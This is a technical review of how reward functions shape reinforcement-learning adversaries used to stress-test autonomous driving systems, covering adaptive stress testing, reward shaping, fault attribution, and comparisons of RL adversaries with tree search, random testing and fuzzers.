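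Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025), in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, try to make ramming less attractive by rewarding three kinds of collision differently. Their adversary earns 1 if only the tested car crashes, 0.5 if both cars crash, −1 if only the adversary crashes, and 0 otherwise. If ramming crashes both cars 98% of the time and has no effect the other 2%, it earns 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49 on average. A subtler attack, such as squeezing the tested car into a third vehicle, earns 1 when it works. If it has no effect when it fails, it must work more than 49% of the time to earn more than ramming.

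The threshold can easily be higher. An attack that works 60% of the time but makes the adversary crash alone 15% of the time earns 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45, so ramming still earns more. Discounting also raises the threshold. If ramming takes 20 steps and the subtler attack takes 60, a discount factor of 0.99 cuts the subtler attack's reward by a third relative to ramming's, and that attack must work 73% of the time. A half-trained adversary is unlikely to have any attack that reliable except ramming, so it will probably learn to ram first and may never switch to another attack.

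Lowering the reward for a shared crash from 0.5 to 0.1 would cut the 49% threshold to just under 10%, but it would also reduce the reward for finding real faults. When one car follows another in a single lane, any collision between them involves both, so the adversary can't earn the full 1. The imitation network that Kuutti and colleagues tested kept accelerating towards a slowing car, which was clearly its own fault. With the shared reward at 0.5, that crash would earn the adversary the same as a deliberate sideswipe, because the reward depends on which cars crashed rather than which driver made the mistake.

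Srinivasan and colleagues first trained a PPO driver on a simulated four-lane motorway among rule-based cars. They then froze that driver and trained the adversary against it with TD3. Finally, they trained a new PPO driver among the trained adversaries, where it earned more reward and lasted longer than the first driver had.

Most of the reward tuning they describe concerns the tested driver. An early reward for every second at a positive speed made the driver too cautious. They then gave a large reward for high speed, and the driver accelerated constantly and soon crashed. With a smaller speed reward, it learned to survive by changing lanes, but it kept switching between two or three lanes. A constant reward of 0.3 for staying in the right-hand lane stopped that. Each of these rewards would have given the adversary a driver with different weaknesses to attack.

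There is little evidence that the adversary's reward works well. Srinivasan and colleagues judge that it did because the tested driver's reward fell, but that reward also includes speed and lane position, so it could fall without any more crashes. They don't report in how many crashes only the tested car was hit, or any ablation (a comparison run with part of the reward changed or removed). We therefore can't tell whether giving the adversary half the reward for a shared crash reduced ramming.

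The choice of TD3 is also puzzling because it produces continuous actions, while the study's action list has five discrete items: change left, stay, change right, speed up and slow down. The paper doesn't explain how it converts TD3's output into one of these actions. If it rounded the output to the nearest item, a slightly larger value could turn "change right" into "speed up", and the critic's gradient would be of little use for training the actor.

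### Rewarding the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing discourages ramming in another way, by charging the adversary for implausible moves. Lee and colleagues define the reward for a move x in state s as follows:

R(s, x) = R_E, if the episode ends in a failure

R(s, x) = −d, if the episode ends without a failure

R(s, x) = log p(x | s), at every earlier step

Here p(x | s) is the probability of the move in real operation, and R_E is a fixed reward of zero or more. The miss distance d measures how close the episode came to a failure. If no such measure exists, a large constant can replace d. The discount factor is 1.

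The most likely failure gets the highest reward, because the step rewards are logarithms that add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability. The total reward for a failure episode is R_E plus that logarithm.

Suppose real front cars cruise in 90% of steps, slow gently in 9% and brake hard in 1%. One crash involves three steps of hard braking and seven of cruising, so its log-probability is 3 × log 0.01 + 7 × log 0.9 = −14.6. Another involves four steps of gentle slowing and six of cruising, which gives −10.3. The second crash is 73 times as likely, and the adversary's reward for it is 4.3 higher.

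Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that a search for the most likely failure has the advantage that no other failure is more likely than the one found. This holds only if the search finds the true optimum, and they warn that it can settle on a local one. The sign of the step reward in their formula is also worth checking before reuse, because as printed it would reward unlikely moves, although their explanation makes clear that they intend the opposite.

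The penalty for ending without a failure must be large. In the example, cruising for all 100 steps has a log-probability of −10.5, so with a penalty of only 1 it would score −11.5 in total. With R_E at 0, the hard-braking crash scores −14.6, so an adversary that had found only that crash would score higher by causing none. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) makes the penalty very large for this reason, so that the search first finds a failure and only then makes it more likely. In the crosswalk test, Koren and colleagues subtracted 10,000 for a missed collision and another 1,000 for every metre between pedestrian and car at the end. Their network's best attack in the first scenario lost only 62 for unlikely moves, so ending one metre closer raised the reward by about 16 times that amount.

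The crosswalk test also replaced the log-probability with −log(1 + M), where M is the Mahalanobis distance, the number of standard deviations between a move and the average move. This can change which failure looks most likely. Suppose the pedestrian can cause a crash with one push of four standard deviations or four pushes of one standard deviation each. Under a normal distribution, the four small pushes are about 400 times as likely. But their total penalty is 4 × log 2 = 2.8, while the penalty for the single large push is log 5 = 1.6, so the adversary earns more reward for the large push. Later studies used M itself, which penalizes the two attacks equally.

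The reward also doesn't depend on severity. Lee and colleagues note that all failures earn the same R_E, and that after finding the first one, the search optimizes only for likelihood. A slight scrape that is twice as likely as a fatal crash will therefore score higher.

A more serious problem arises before the adversary has found any failure. If the penalty is constant, episodes differ only in how likely their moves were, so the adversary learns to make ordinary moves, which a mature system handles well. An untrained adversary that picks evenly among three moves has a 1 in 81 chance of slowing gently at four given steps. Once it has learned to cruise 98% of the time and splits the rest evenly between the other two moves, that chance is 1 in 100 million.

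Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) describe this problem in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* and test it at a simulated crosswalk. With a distance term in the final penalty, a PPO adversary found failures quickly, and they were more likely than the failures tree search found. Without the term, it found none in 100 rounds of training. But they had also moved the pedestrian's starting point from 4 to 6 metres away. The average move led to a collision in the first scenario, whereas a collision in the second required unlikely moves, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the distance term. Tree search still found failures in the second scenario. When they doubled the number of steps, only Go-Explore, a method designed for rare rewards, found any.

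### Sparse rewards, dense rewards and shaping

A sparse reward, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, matches the tester's aim exactly but gives an untrained adversary almost nothing to learn from. A dense reward gives feedback at every step, for instance by rewarding a small gap between vehicles. The adversary can then learn from episodes without a collision, but it might find a way to collect the dense reward without ever causing one.

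Suppose the adversarial front car earns 0.05 for each step with a gap below 5 metres and 1 for a collision, which ends the episode. If it reaches a gap of 5 metres with 80 steps left, causing a crash at once earns 1, while staying just ahead of the follower for the remaining steps earns about 2.8 with a discount factor of 0.99. The best policy under this reward is therefore to avoid crashing. A tester might conclude that the follower is safe, when the adversary had no reason to make it fail. In one published comparison, an inverse-distance reward misled a DQN adversary.

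Adaptive stress testing avoids this problem by counting the miss distance only once, at the end. But a distance can still rank episodes badly. Lee and colleagues used the straight-line distance between aircraft at their closest point, while their definition of a near mid-air collision allows 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Two aircraft that pass 510 feet apart at the same height fall outside the definition by 10 feet, while two that pass one directly above the other, 150 feet apart, fall outside it by 50 feet. The straight-line distance still ranks the second pair as much closer to failure, because 150 feet is less than 510.

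Potential-based shaping adds a dense reward that can't change which policy is best. The tester chooses a function Φ(s), called the potential, that is higher in states that seem closer to a failure. At each step, the adversary receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode of T steps, these extra rewards add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero whenever an episode ends, the total is −Φ(s₀). It depends only on the starting state, which the adversary doesn't control. Every policy gains the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays as it was.

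For the two cars, the potential could be minus the gap divided by 50 metres. An episode that starts with a gap of 40 metres has a starting potential of −0.8, so the shaping rewards always add up to 0.8. The shaping reward is 0.028 for closing the gap from 40 to 39 metres, 0.008 for staying at 40, and −0.012 for falling back from 39 to 40. The adversary gets immediate feedback on each move, but it can't increase its total shaping reward by hovering near the follower, because the total is the same whether it hovers, attacks or drives away.

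The guarantee holds only if the shaping uses the same discount factor as the return and the potential depends on the state but not the action. The potential must also be zero whenever an episode ends, including at the time limit, which is easy to forget. If the tester leaves the potential at its ordinary value when time runs out, finishing with a gap of 5 metres instead of 40 earns an extra 0.26. A collision on the last step earns 0.37, so near misses would become a serious alternative to crashes.

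Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but training may not reach it. In one of Kuutti and colleagues' training runs, the front car repeatedly sped up to make the follower accelerate. Whenever speeding up widens the gap, a potential that favors smaller gaps penalizes this first step, and the adversary might learn a simpler attack instead. If a bad reward makes ramming the best policy, shaping doesn't fix that and only helps the adversary learn to ram sooner.

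### Excluding failures that teach the tester nothing

A tester can change what counts as a failure. When the pedestrian turned out to be to blame in two of three crosswalk scenarios, Koren and colleagues proposed counting only collisions for which the tested car was responsible. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, carried this out with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules under which no collisions would happen if everyone followed them. For a car travelling at speed v₁ behind another at v₂, RSS requires a gap of at least

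v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + ρa)² / 2b₁ − v₂² / 2b₂

Here ρ is the response time, a is the maximum allowed acceleration, b₁ is the minimum braking required of the rear car, and b₂ is the maximum braking possible for the front car. A similar rule covers sideways distance. A car behaves improperly if both distances become too short and it fails to brake as the rules require. Corso and colleagues count a collision as a failure only if the tested car behaved improperly for more than a set share of the episode.

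They trained one adversary with the ordinary reward and one with the RSS version, and sampled 1,000 episodes from each. Under the ordinary reward, the tested car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. In one example, a pedestrian walked into its side as it drove past. Under the RSS reward, every collision involved some improper behaviour, and in most of them it lasted more than a quarter of the episode. In one, the car failed to stop for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it. Sensor noise caused that failure, and the adversary controlled the noise, so blaming the car is justified only if the noise model is realistic.

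Blame also depends heavily on the chosen constants. Corso and colleagues set the response time to zero because their simulated driver reacts without delay. With their other values, two cars travelling at 30 metres per second then need no gap. A response time of one second would require a gap of about 35 metres.

Rules like these can also hide faults. Under RSS, behaviour is improper only once a situation is already dangerous. In the earlier crosswalk test, the fault worth finding was that the car ignored people until they stepped into the road. If the car then brakes as hard as the rules require and still hits someone, the collision could count as blameless under RSS, and the reward could steer the adversary away from it.

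In a separate experiment, Corso and colleagues added a bonus for failures whose paths differed from those already found. Two cars approached a crosswalk with a pedestrian on each side. With the ordinary reward, all 25 failures the search found involved a pedestrian moving too close to a stopped car. With the bonus, 15 were still of that kind, but 4 came from a car braking too little for a pedestrian and 6 from the second car following too closely. The bonus doesn't require a rule for deciding who is at fault, so it is hard to specify incorrectly. However, it measures differences in position, so two paths with the same cause can count as different failures.

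Another way to show that a failure was avoidable is to find a system that avoids it. Lee and colleagues ran two simulators side by side, one with the ACAS X prototype and one with TCAS, the older collision avoidance system it was meant to replace. The search gained R_E if ACAS X failed and lost R_E if TCAS did. The reward also included the miss distances, with opposite signs, and the log-probabilities from both simulators. From 2,700 two-aircraft encounters they kept 27,000 paths, of which 28 contained a near mid-air collision. The number was 39 when they reversed the roles of the two systems. The comparison exposed a trade-off in ACAS X, which gives fewer unnecessary alerts because it waits longer, but this can leave too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending very fast.

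The method misses faults that the two systems share, because the gain and the loss cancel. One example might be the fault in which three aircraft all receive the same climb rate, which the developers of both systems were working on. The method also gives imperfect evidence that a failure was avoidable. Both simulators start from the same random seeds, but once the aircraft behave differently, those seeds can produce different disturbances, so the older system may have avoided the failure partly because its encounter became easier.

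Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, estimate directly whether a collision is still avoidable. They define a value for each state of the tested car:

V(s) = min over driving policies of ( max over time of h(s_t) )

The function h is −1 while other vehicles keep their distance and positive when one comes too close. V(s) is the value of h at the worst moment of the episode, given the best possible driver. If V(s) is zero or less, at least one way of driving stays safe from that state on. Chen and colleagues call the set of these states the largest feasible region.

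The tested car always drives in its own way, so its journeys alone can't show the whole region. Chen and colleagues therefore learn V from recorded journeys by several driving programs, with a loss that pulls the estimate towards the safest action recorded in each state. PPO then trains the adversary. As long as the tested car stays inside the region, the adversary learns from an ordinary attack reward. When a step starts or ends outside it, the adversary should learn to reduce the danger instead. In simulated traffic, this produced more near misses than ordinary driving but fewer than an unrestricted PPO adversary, and Chen and colleagues report a significant reduction in unavoidable collisions. A simpler PPO adversary with a fixed penalty for pushing the car out of the region produced a similar pattern of near misses. *SaFeR* (2026) also learns the region from recorded data and uses it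 as a safety boundary for generated traffic.

This restriction probably makes the test miss some of its most useful failures. Just before any collision, there is a moment when nothing can prevent it, so the tested car always leaves the feasible region first. The update uses only the states before and after each step, so it can't distinguish a car that the adversary pushed out from one that left through its own mistake. An adversary that reliably provokes avoidable mistakes would therefore learn to stop provoking them. The estimate also depends on the recordings. If none of the recorded drivers tried a certain escape, the method may wrongly treat a collision as unavoidable.

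Zhu, Sidhu and Redmill (2024), in *Training Adversarial yet Safe Agent to Characterize Safety Performance*, go further and penalise all collisions. Their adversarial front car's reward is highest when the follower is 0.25 metres behind it, falls as the gap grows, and is zero beyond 20 metres. A collision gives the lowest reward. They compare tested cars by how aggressive the adversary can be without causing a crash, since a safer car should tolerate more aggression. They consider this fairer than counting the episodes until the first collision, a count that also depends on the training method.

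To check the idea, Zhu and colleagues trained three adversaries against each of two versions of one driving program, which kept minimum gaps of 10 and 20 metres. The adversaries facing the more cautious version braked harder, as expected. None of the six caused a crash when the cars shared a lane. In a second test, where the adversary cut in from the next lane, crash rates were between 0.5% and 3.5%. When comparing aggressiveness, they left out situations with less than 0.2 seconds to a collision, because nothing the adversary does then makes any difference.

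A test like this can rank cars, but it shows their faults only indirectly. If a follower fails to brake in some situation, the adversary learns to behave gently there, so an engineer sees unusually mild behavior instead of a crash to study. The low discount factor of 0.8 also gives the adversary little incentive to prepare attacks that take more than two seconds, because at five decisions a second, a reward two seconds away counts for only 11% of its value.

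### Adjustable attack strength

Instead of choosing one level of aggression, a tester can make it adjustable. In ExamPPO, the method of Guo and colleagues, an angle α between 0 and 90 degrees sets the attack strength. The adversary observes this angle, and its reward at each step is

r = sin(α) · r_attack + cos(α) · r_efficiency + penalties + collision term

The attack reward has four parts: keeping close to the tested car, slowing it down, braking hard near it and blocking its path. The efficiency reward encourages the adversary to keep moving at a reasonable speed. As α rises, the weight shifts smoothly from driving well to attacking. The collision term changes abruptly, because it is based on a reward of −1 for a collision at the two lowest of five levels and +1 at the other three.

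Guo and colleagues tested three drivers at a simulated junction without traffic lights: a rule-based driver, a PPO driver, and a PPO driver with memory of earlier steps. The table shows how often each one crashed.

| Level | Weight on attack | Collision reward | Rule-based | PPO | PPO with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | −1 | 2% | 0% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.45 | −1 | 0% | 0% | 24% |
| 3 | 0.71 | +1 | 28% | 44% | 32% |
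| 4 | 0.89 | +1 | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 | 0.99 | +1 | 98% | 96% | 98% |

Between levels 2 and 3, the attack gets stronger and the collision reward is reversed, so either change or both could explain why the rule-based and PPO drivers crash more often. The weight on attack clearly matters, because the largest jump in crash rates comes between levels 3 and 4, where the collision reward stays the same. A run with the collision reward held fixed at all levels would separate the two effects.

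The adversary also earns attack reward when the tested car does things that a safe driver should do. Before weighting, it earns 1 at every step in which the tested car is almost stationary, and 0.8 for blocking the car's path. A tested car that stops and waits behind an obstacle therefore gives the adversary reward at every step. At the highest level, the adversary nearly stopped in the tested car's lane and blocked it completely. On a simulated motorway at that level, 80% of episodes ended in a collision, but Guo and colleagues counted a decision failure by the tested car in only 34%.

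Each strength setting can miss different faults. At low strength, the adversary avoids collisions, so a fault that appears only in a crash may go unnoticed. At high strength, it can rely on blocking, so it has little reason to look for attacks that depend on a subtle mistake. Failures don't always increase with strength. On the motorway, the collision rate fell from 20% at level 3 to 12% at level 4 before rising to 80%.

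That makes it risky to rely on a single robustness score. Guo and colleagues raise the strength until the tested car fails, and describe the driver with memory as the most robust of the three. But that driver crashed in 30% of episodes at the weakest setting, where the others almost never did. At level 3 it completed 66% of journeys, compared with 72% for the rule-based driver.

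## Which algorithms find the most failures in direct comparisons?

Direct comparisons of adversaries have not produced a stable ranking. In one study, PPO caused more vehicle collisions than the other discrete algorithms at a four-way junction, but none at a T-junction. In another, a learning method appeared to beat random testing, but only matched it when both used the same crash detection. DQN then beat random testing on two routes but did worse on a third. The results depend heavily on whether the adversaries faced the same system with the same amount of simulation, and on how often that system fails without an adversary.

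### Seven adversaries at two junctions

Sharif and Marijan (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Policies*, compared the algorithms in CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving. They trained a driver with each algorithm, using images from a front camera as input, and chose the best driver as the system under test. They then kept that driver fixed while training an adversary with each algorithm, and measured the driver's errors near each adversary. The adversaries trained for fewer iterations than the drivers.

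All the adversaries learned from the same reward function, which was designed to make the tested car collide or leave the road. This removes one difference between them, but the reward can still suit some algorithms better than others. Sharif and Marijan think PPO often gets stuck on poor actions because it is sensitive to large, rare rewards. They also suggest that a reward focused more closely on the attack might expose more faults.

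The 2021 version of the study covers six algorithms with discrete actions at a four-way junction. Every adversary attacked the same A3C driver because it had done best. The table shows the driver's errors on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Adversary | Collisions with vehicles | Collisions with objects | Off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only learned driver present | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| None, among other learned drivers | 0 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
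| PPO | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| A3C | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| IMPALA | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| A2C | 0 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Plain policy gradient | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| DQN | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

The clearest result is the PPO adversary's 0.35 in the first column. It is probably a real effect, because the tested car hit no other vehicle in either run without an adversary.

The other two columns are much harder to interpret. Near every adversary, the tested car left the road more often than when it was the only learned driver, but less often than when it drove among other learned drivers. Whether the adversaries appear to have made its driving worse or better therefore depends on the baseline. Sharif and Marijan also report that their A2C agents failed to make useful decisions as drivers or as adversaries, and that the A2C drivers stood still. Yet the tested car's off-road score was 0.19 near the A2C adversary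 and 0.18 near the PPO adversary, so an adversary that barely acts can apparently do as well on this measure as one that has learned to attack.

The scores are probably shares of time rather than counts of crashes, because Sharif and Marijan describe drivers with off-road scores of 0.51 to 0.90 as off the road for most of the test. They averaged the driver tests over five episodes of 2,000 steps. If the adversary tests were the same length, a car that stayed pressed against another vehicle for one whole episode would add 0.2 to the average, so PPO's 0.35 could come from two collisions. The car tested against the PPO adversary also slowed down about halfway through the test, as it might if it had crashed and never driven away.

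In 2022, Sharif and Marijan added a T-junction and replaced the plain policy gradient with two continuous algorithms, DDPG and TD3. PPO again led the discrete algorithms at the four-way junction, with 0.35, but it scored 0 at the T-junction, where IMPALA led. TD3 beat DDPG by 0.18 to 0 at the four-way junction but lost by 0.19 to 0.57 at the T-junction. Sharif and Marijan had judged IMPALA unsuccessful at training adversaries in the 2021 version, but they judged it successful in the 2022 version.

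These figures don't show that DDPG, with 0.57, is a stronger adversary than PPO, because the two attacked different drivers. The software couldn't run agents with discrete and continuous actions in the same simulation, so the discrete adversaries, including PPO, attacked an A3C driver, and the continuous ones, including DDPG and TD3, attacked a TD3 driver. A PPO adversary with continuous actions could have attacked the TD3 driver and made the comparison possible.

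A further version of the study tested drivers without an adversary on five road layouts. A TD3 driver hit no other vehicle, while an A3C driver scored 0.1 at a four-way junction and 0 on the other layouts. If the TD3 driver under attack was equally safe without an adversary, the adversaries caused essentially all of its collisions with vehicles. The A3C adversary's score of 0.06 is less convincing, since an A3C driver scored higher than that at the four-way junction without an adversary.

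### MORLOT against random testing

An adversary that chooses its moves at random needs no training, so a trained one should find more failures to justify the training. MORLOT, a method that Haq and colleagues presented in 2023, seemed to do so. They tested it on TransFuser, a neural network that ranked first on CARLA's public driving leaderboard at the time. The adversary controlled the car in front, a pedestrian and the weather. It tried to make TransFuser leave its lane, hit the car in front, hit the pedestrian, hit a fixed object, arrive late or break a traffic rule.

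MORLOT uses the original form of Q-learning, which stores its value estimates in a table instead of a neural network. It keeps one table for each of the six requirements. At each step it picks the requirement that earned the highest reward on the previous step, excluding any that TransFuser has already broken, and takes the best action from that requirement's table.

Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated the experiment on a straight road, a left turn and a right turn. They ran each method 20 times on each route, for four hours each time. They found a setting in the published code, undocumented at first, that controls how the program detects collisions. With the default value, random testing recorded a collision only if the distance between two objects fell to zero. The simulator's collision sensors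 often register contact while the reported distance is still slightly above zero, so random testing missed most of its collisions. MORLOT didn't have this problem, because its code set the distance to the failure threshold whenever a sensor reported a violation.

The table shows the average number of violations per four-hour run.

| Route | MORLOT | Random, sensors on | Random, default setting |
|---|---|---|---|
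| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

Random testing recorded no collisions with the car in front in any of its 60 runs with the default setting, but averaged 1.5, 9.2 and 0.45 on the three routes with the sensors on. MORLOT's apparent lead came from this measurement error. After correcting it, Giamattei and colleagues found no significant difference in how many of the six requirements each method broke or how quickly.

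The totals count some events twice. On the left turn, a collision with the car in front usually came with a lane departure, and each counts as a violation. This raises both methods' totals, so it doesn't affect the comparison much, but 16 violations aren't necessarily 16 separate faults.

The replication also explains why MORLOT learned so little. Its description of the situation contains 19 numbers, such as positions and speeds, and the program joins their exact values into a label for a row of the table. If the front car is a centimetre further along than last time, the label is new and the row is empty. Giamattei and colleagues counted the rows during training and found that their number grew almost as fast as the number of actions, so the adversary hardly ever returned to a situation it had encountered before. It was therefore choosing actions nearly at random, so it makes sense that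 it performed like random testing.

A second problem was how MORLOT chose between tables. Driving near fixed objects earned a fairly high reward, although no method made TransFuser hit one. Once MORLOT had made TransFuser violate the easy requirements, it kept choosing the table for fixed objects and spent the rest of its four hours trying to cause that collision.

These faults weaken the evidence for MORLOT's published lead over random testing, but they are faults in one design and don't show that reinforcement learning in general is no better than chance. The original study also reported a lead over search-based methods, but Giamattei and colleagues did not rerun those methods.

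### Replacing the table with a network

Giamattei and colleagues then tried DQN, whose network can give similar values to similar situations. They simplified the task to one failure, a collision with the car in front, and ended each episode when that collision happened or when TransFuser overtook. They again ran every method 20 times for four hours on each route.

DQN caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight road and the right turn, but fewer on the left turn. All three differences were statistically significant. On the straight road, DQN found its first collision about an hour earlier on average than random testing and needed less than half the time to reach the same number of collisions. Table-based Q-learning again matched random testing in all three scenarios, which suggests that DQN's neural network mattered more than the simpler task.

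The absolute numbers are small, with up to two collisions per four-hour run on the right turn, and they include failures during training. For roughly the first 50 minutes, DQN was still exploring and did no better than random testing, so its whole advantage came from the remaining three hours. Sharif and Marijan counted only what their adversaries did after training, which leaves out the simulator time used to train them. Counts that include training are more useful to a tester with a fixed amount of simulator time.

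DQN did worse on the left turn because of its reward. At each step without a collision, the adversary earned one divided by its distance to the tested car, which came to at most about 100. A collision earned 1,000,000. DQN learned to turn the front car around and drive it back towards TransFuser. This led to collisions on the right turn but only brought the cars closer together on the left.

Here the reward favours a crash, unlike in the earlier example of the hovering front car, where avoiding one was the best policy. With a discount factor of 0.99, collecting 100 at every step forever would give the adversary a discounted return of 10,000, while a collision 400 steps away would still contribute about 18,000. But DQN had to experience collisions to learn this, and they were rare, whereas the distance reward arrived at every step. DQN did not discover the better policy within four hours.

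Random testing had an unusual advantage on that route. Only 4 of the 17 available actions changed the front car's steering or throttle, each by a small amount, and random choices tended to cancel out. The front car therefore drove almost straight ahead into an obstacle at the start of the curve. It stopped with its rear in the lane, and TransFuser ran into the car.

DQN caused the same kind of crash on the other two routes by steering the front car into obstacles at the side of the road. In all the failures that Giamattei and colleagues plotted, the front car had stopped partly in TransFuser's lane and TransFuser failed to avoid it. So DQN doubled the number of collisions on two routes but exposed the same weakness. The extra collisions would have added little to an engineer's list of distinct faults.

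Giamattei and colleagues recommend letting the adversary observe the tested car's position relative to its own, so that experience from one part of the road helps on another. They also recommend having it choose manoeuvres such as "change lane" instead of tiny changes in throttle, or hold each action for several steps. These changes might help DQN more than switching to another algorithm, but the researchers didn't test them.

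### One combined reward or several

MORLOT's trouble with fixed objects raises the question of how an adversary should pursue several failures at once. *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared two approaches on six roads in CARLA. Both adversaries used deep Q-learning with the same observations and actions to test the same driver, a neural network called Interfuser. They looked for scenarios in which Interfuser broke several requirements together, for example by colliding and also failing to complete its route.

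One adversary averaged the rewards for all requirements into one number. The other used envelope Q-learning, which keeps a separate value estimate for each requirement. The algorithm draws random weights at the start of each episode, such as 0.8 for collisions and 0.2 for an unfinished route, and the network learns to act well for any weights it receives.

The adversary with separate estimates and the one with an averaged reward were about equally effective in many cases. The first tended to find more violations and covered a wider variety of scenarios, while the second tended to find more severe violations. Which one performed better also depended on the combination of requirements. Wu and colleagues recommend separate estimates for broad coverage and an averaged reward for finding severe failures.

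Drawing new weights for each episode probably produced some of the variety, since it forces the adversary to practise different attacks. The comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because the adversary with separate estimates also used a different training loss.

### Deep reinforcement learning against tree search

Koren and colleagues used their simulated crosswalk to compare two methods of adaptive stress testing: a policy network and Monte Carlo tree search, the older method used in the ACAS X tests. They trained the network with trust region policy optimization, PPO's predecessor, in batches of 4,000 steps. The rewards in the table are penalties for unlikely moves, so a value closer to zero means a more plausible collision.

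| Scenario | Tree search: steps | Network: steps | Tree search: reward | Tree search: reward without sensor noise | Network: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −71 | −62 |
| 2 | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −15 | −1.7 |
| 3 | 1,610 million | 1 million | −161 | −104 | −52 |

The network found a more plausible collision in all three scenarios. Koren and colleagues also state that it needed less than 1% of the simulated steps, but in the second scenario it needed 43%.

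Even the other two percentages depend on an unusual way of counting. The tree search figures are the average for one run multiplied by 100, on the grounds that a tester would need that many runs to trust the result, while the network's figures are not multiplied. A single tree search took about 4.9 million steps in the first scenario, 18,500 in the second and 16.1 million in the third. Compared with a single search, the network was about 6 times as fast in the first scenario and 16 times as fast in the third, but 43 times slower in the second. In the second scenario, a pedestrian who keeps walking gets hit, so a search finds a collision almost at once and a network has little to learn.

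The counts also end at different points, which favours tree search. The tree search count ends at the first simulated collision, though the search may later find a better one, while the network's count includes all training until it converged on a solution.

Part of the difference in reward comes from how each method controlled the simulator. Tree search chose random seeds, each of which determined both the pedestrians' movements and the sensor noise. It couldn't remove the noise without changing the movements, and small amounts of noise added up over a long episode. The network set each quantity separately and also received the pedestrians' positions and speeds relative to the car as input. Excluding the penalty for noise shrinks the gap in the first scenario from 69 to 9. The gap in the third scenario is still 52, perhaps because each seed also tied the two pedestrians' movements together.

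Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, tested more starting conditions. They varied five numbers that describe the positions and speeds of the pedestrian and the car, and split each number's range in two to get 32 regions. They ran tree search and two kinds of network from the centre of each region. One was an ordinary network that took the simulation's state as input, and the other was a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps and received only its own previous action. They also trained a third network, again recurrent, once across all possible starting conditions.

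| Method | Collisions found, out of 32 | Average reward | Best reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 21 | −193 | −146 |
| Ordinary network, trained 32 times | 29 | −230 | −139 |
| Recurrent network, trained 32 times | 30 | −236 | −126 |
| One network for all starts, tested at the centres | 25 | −148 | −99 |
| One network for all starts, tested across each region | 32 | −134 | −92 |

Tree search found the fewest collisions, but its average reward was better than that of either network trained separately for each start. This comparison may be misleading because the averages appear to include only the collisions each method found. If tree search failed mostly in regions where a collision requires unlikely moves, the low-reward collisions found there would have lowered the networks' averages but not its own.

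Koren and Kochenderfer obtained the single network's perfect score by trying many starting points in each region and keeping the best result. At the same 32 points that the other methods used, it found 25 collisions, fewer than the separately trained networks did. However, its collisions were more plausible, and it needed only one training run. This considerably reduces the training needed to cover many starting conditions. The other methods would need 243 runs if each range were divided into three parts instead of two.

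All of these results used a reward that included the pedestrian's final distance from the car. In the 2020 crosswalk test without that distance term, tree search still found failures and PPO found none. Deep reinforcement learning has therefore done better than tree search only when the reward measured how close the adversary came to causing a failure.

### Random testing against fuzzers

A fuzzer starts from a collection of test inputs, makes small changes to them, and keeps those that seem promising. When the system under test is a learned driver or robot controller, the input is usually the starting situation, such as the route, the weather and the positions of other cars. Unlike a trained adversary, this kind of fuzzer makes no decisions after the episode begins.

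*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzzers with random testing on three tasks. These were MountainCar, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley; BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot crosses rough ground; and city driving in CARLA. Each method had five 12-hour runs with different seeds. A failure counted only if a second, more reliable controller succeeded from the same starting situation, which excluded most tests that no controller could pass.

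The table gives the average number of failures per run. The last column gives the number of distinct groups of behaviour among the failures in CARLA.

| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA | Groups of behaviour in CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 | 10.4 |
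| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 | 8.4 |

MDPFuzz found the most failures on all three tasks, although its results in CARLA varied widely between runs. Random testing came second on two tasks and fourth on the third. Kang and colleagues tested an updated, simpler version of MDPFuzz because a replication study had found that simplified versions often did better than the original, which used a statistical model to steer towards unfamiliar situations.

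Random testing owes much of its success to speed, so guided methods are more useful when simulation is slow. In BipedalWalker, random testing completed about 445,000 tests in 12 hours, while QDFuzz, an evolutionary method that tries to collect many different kinds of failure, completed 132,000. Random testing found more failures in total, even though only 1.8% of its tests found one, compared with 5.6% for QDFuzz. In CARLA, each test takes so long to simulate that all the methods completed roughly 2,000, and QDFuzz found the most failures.

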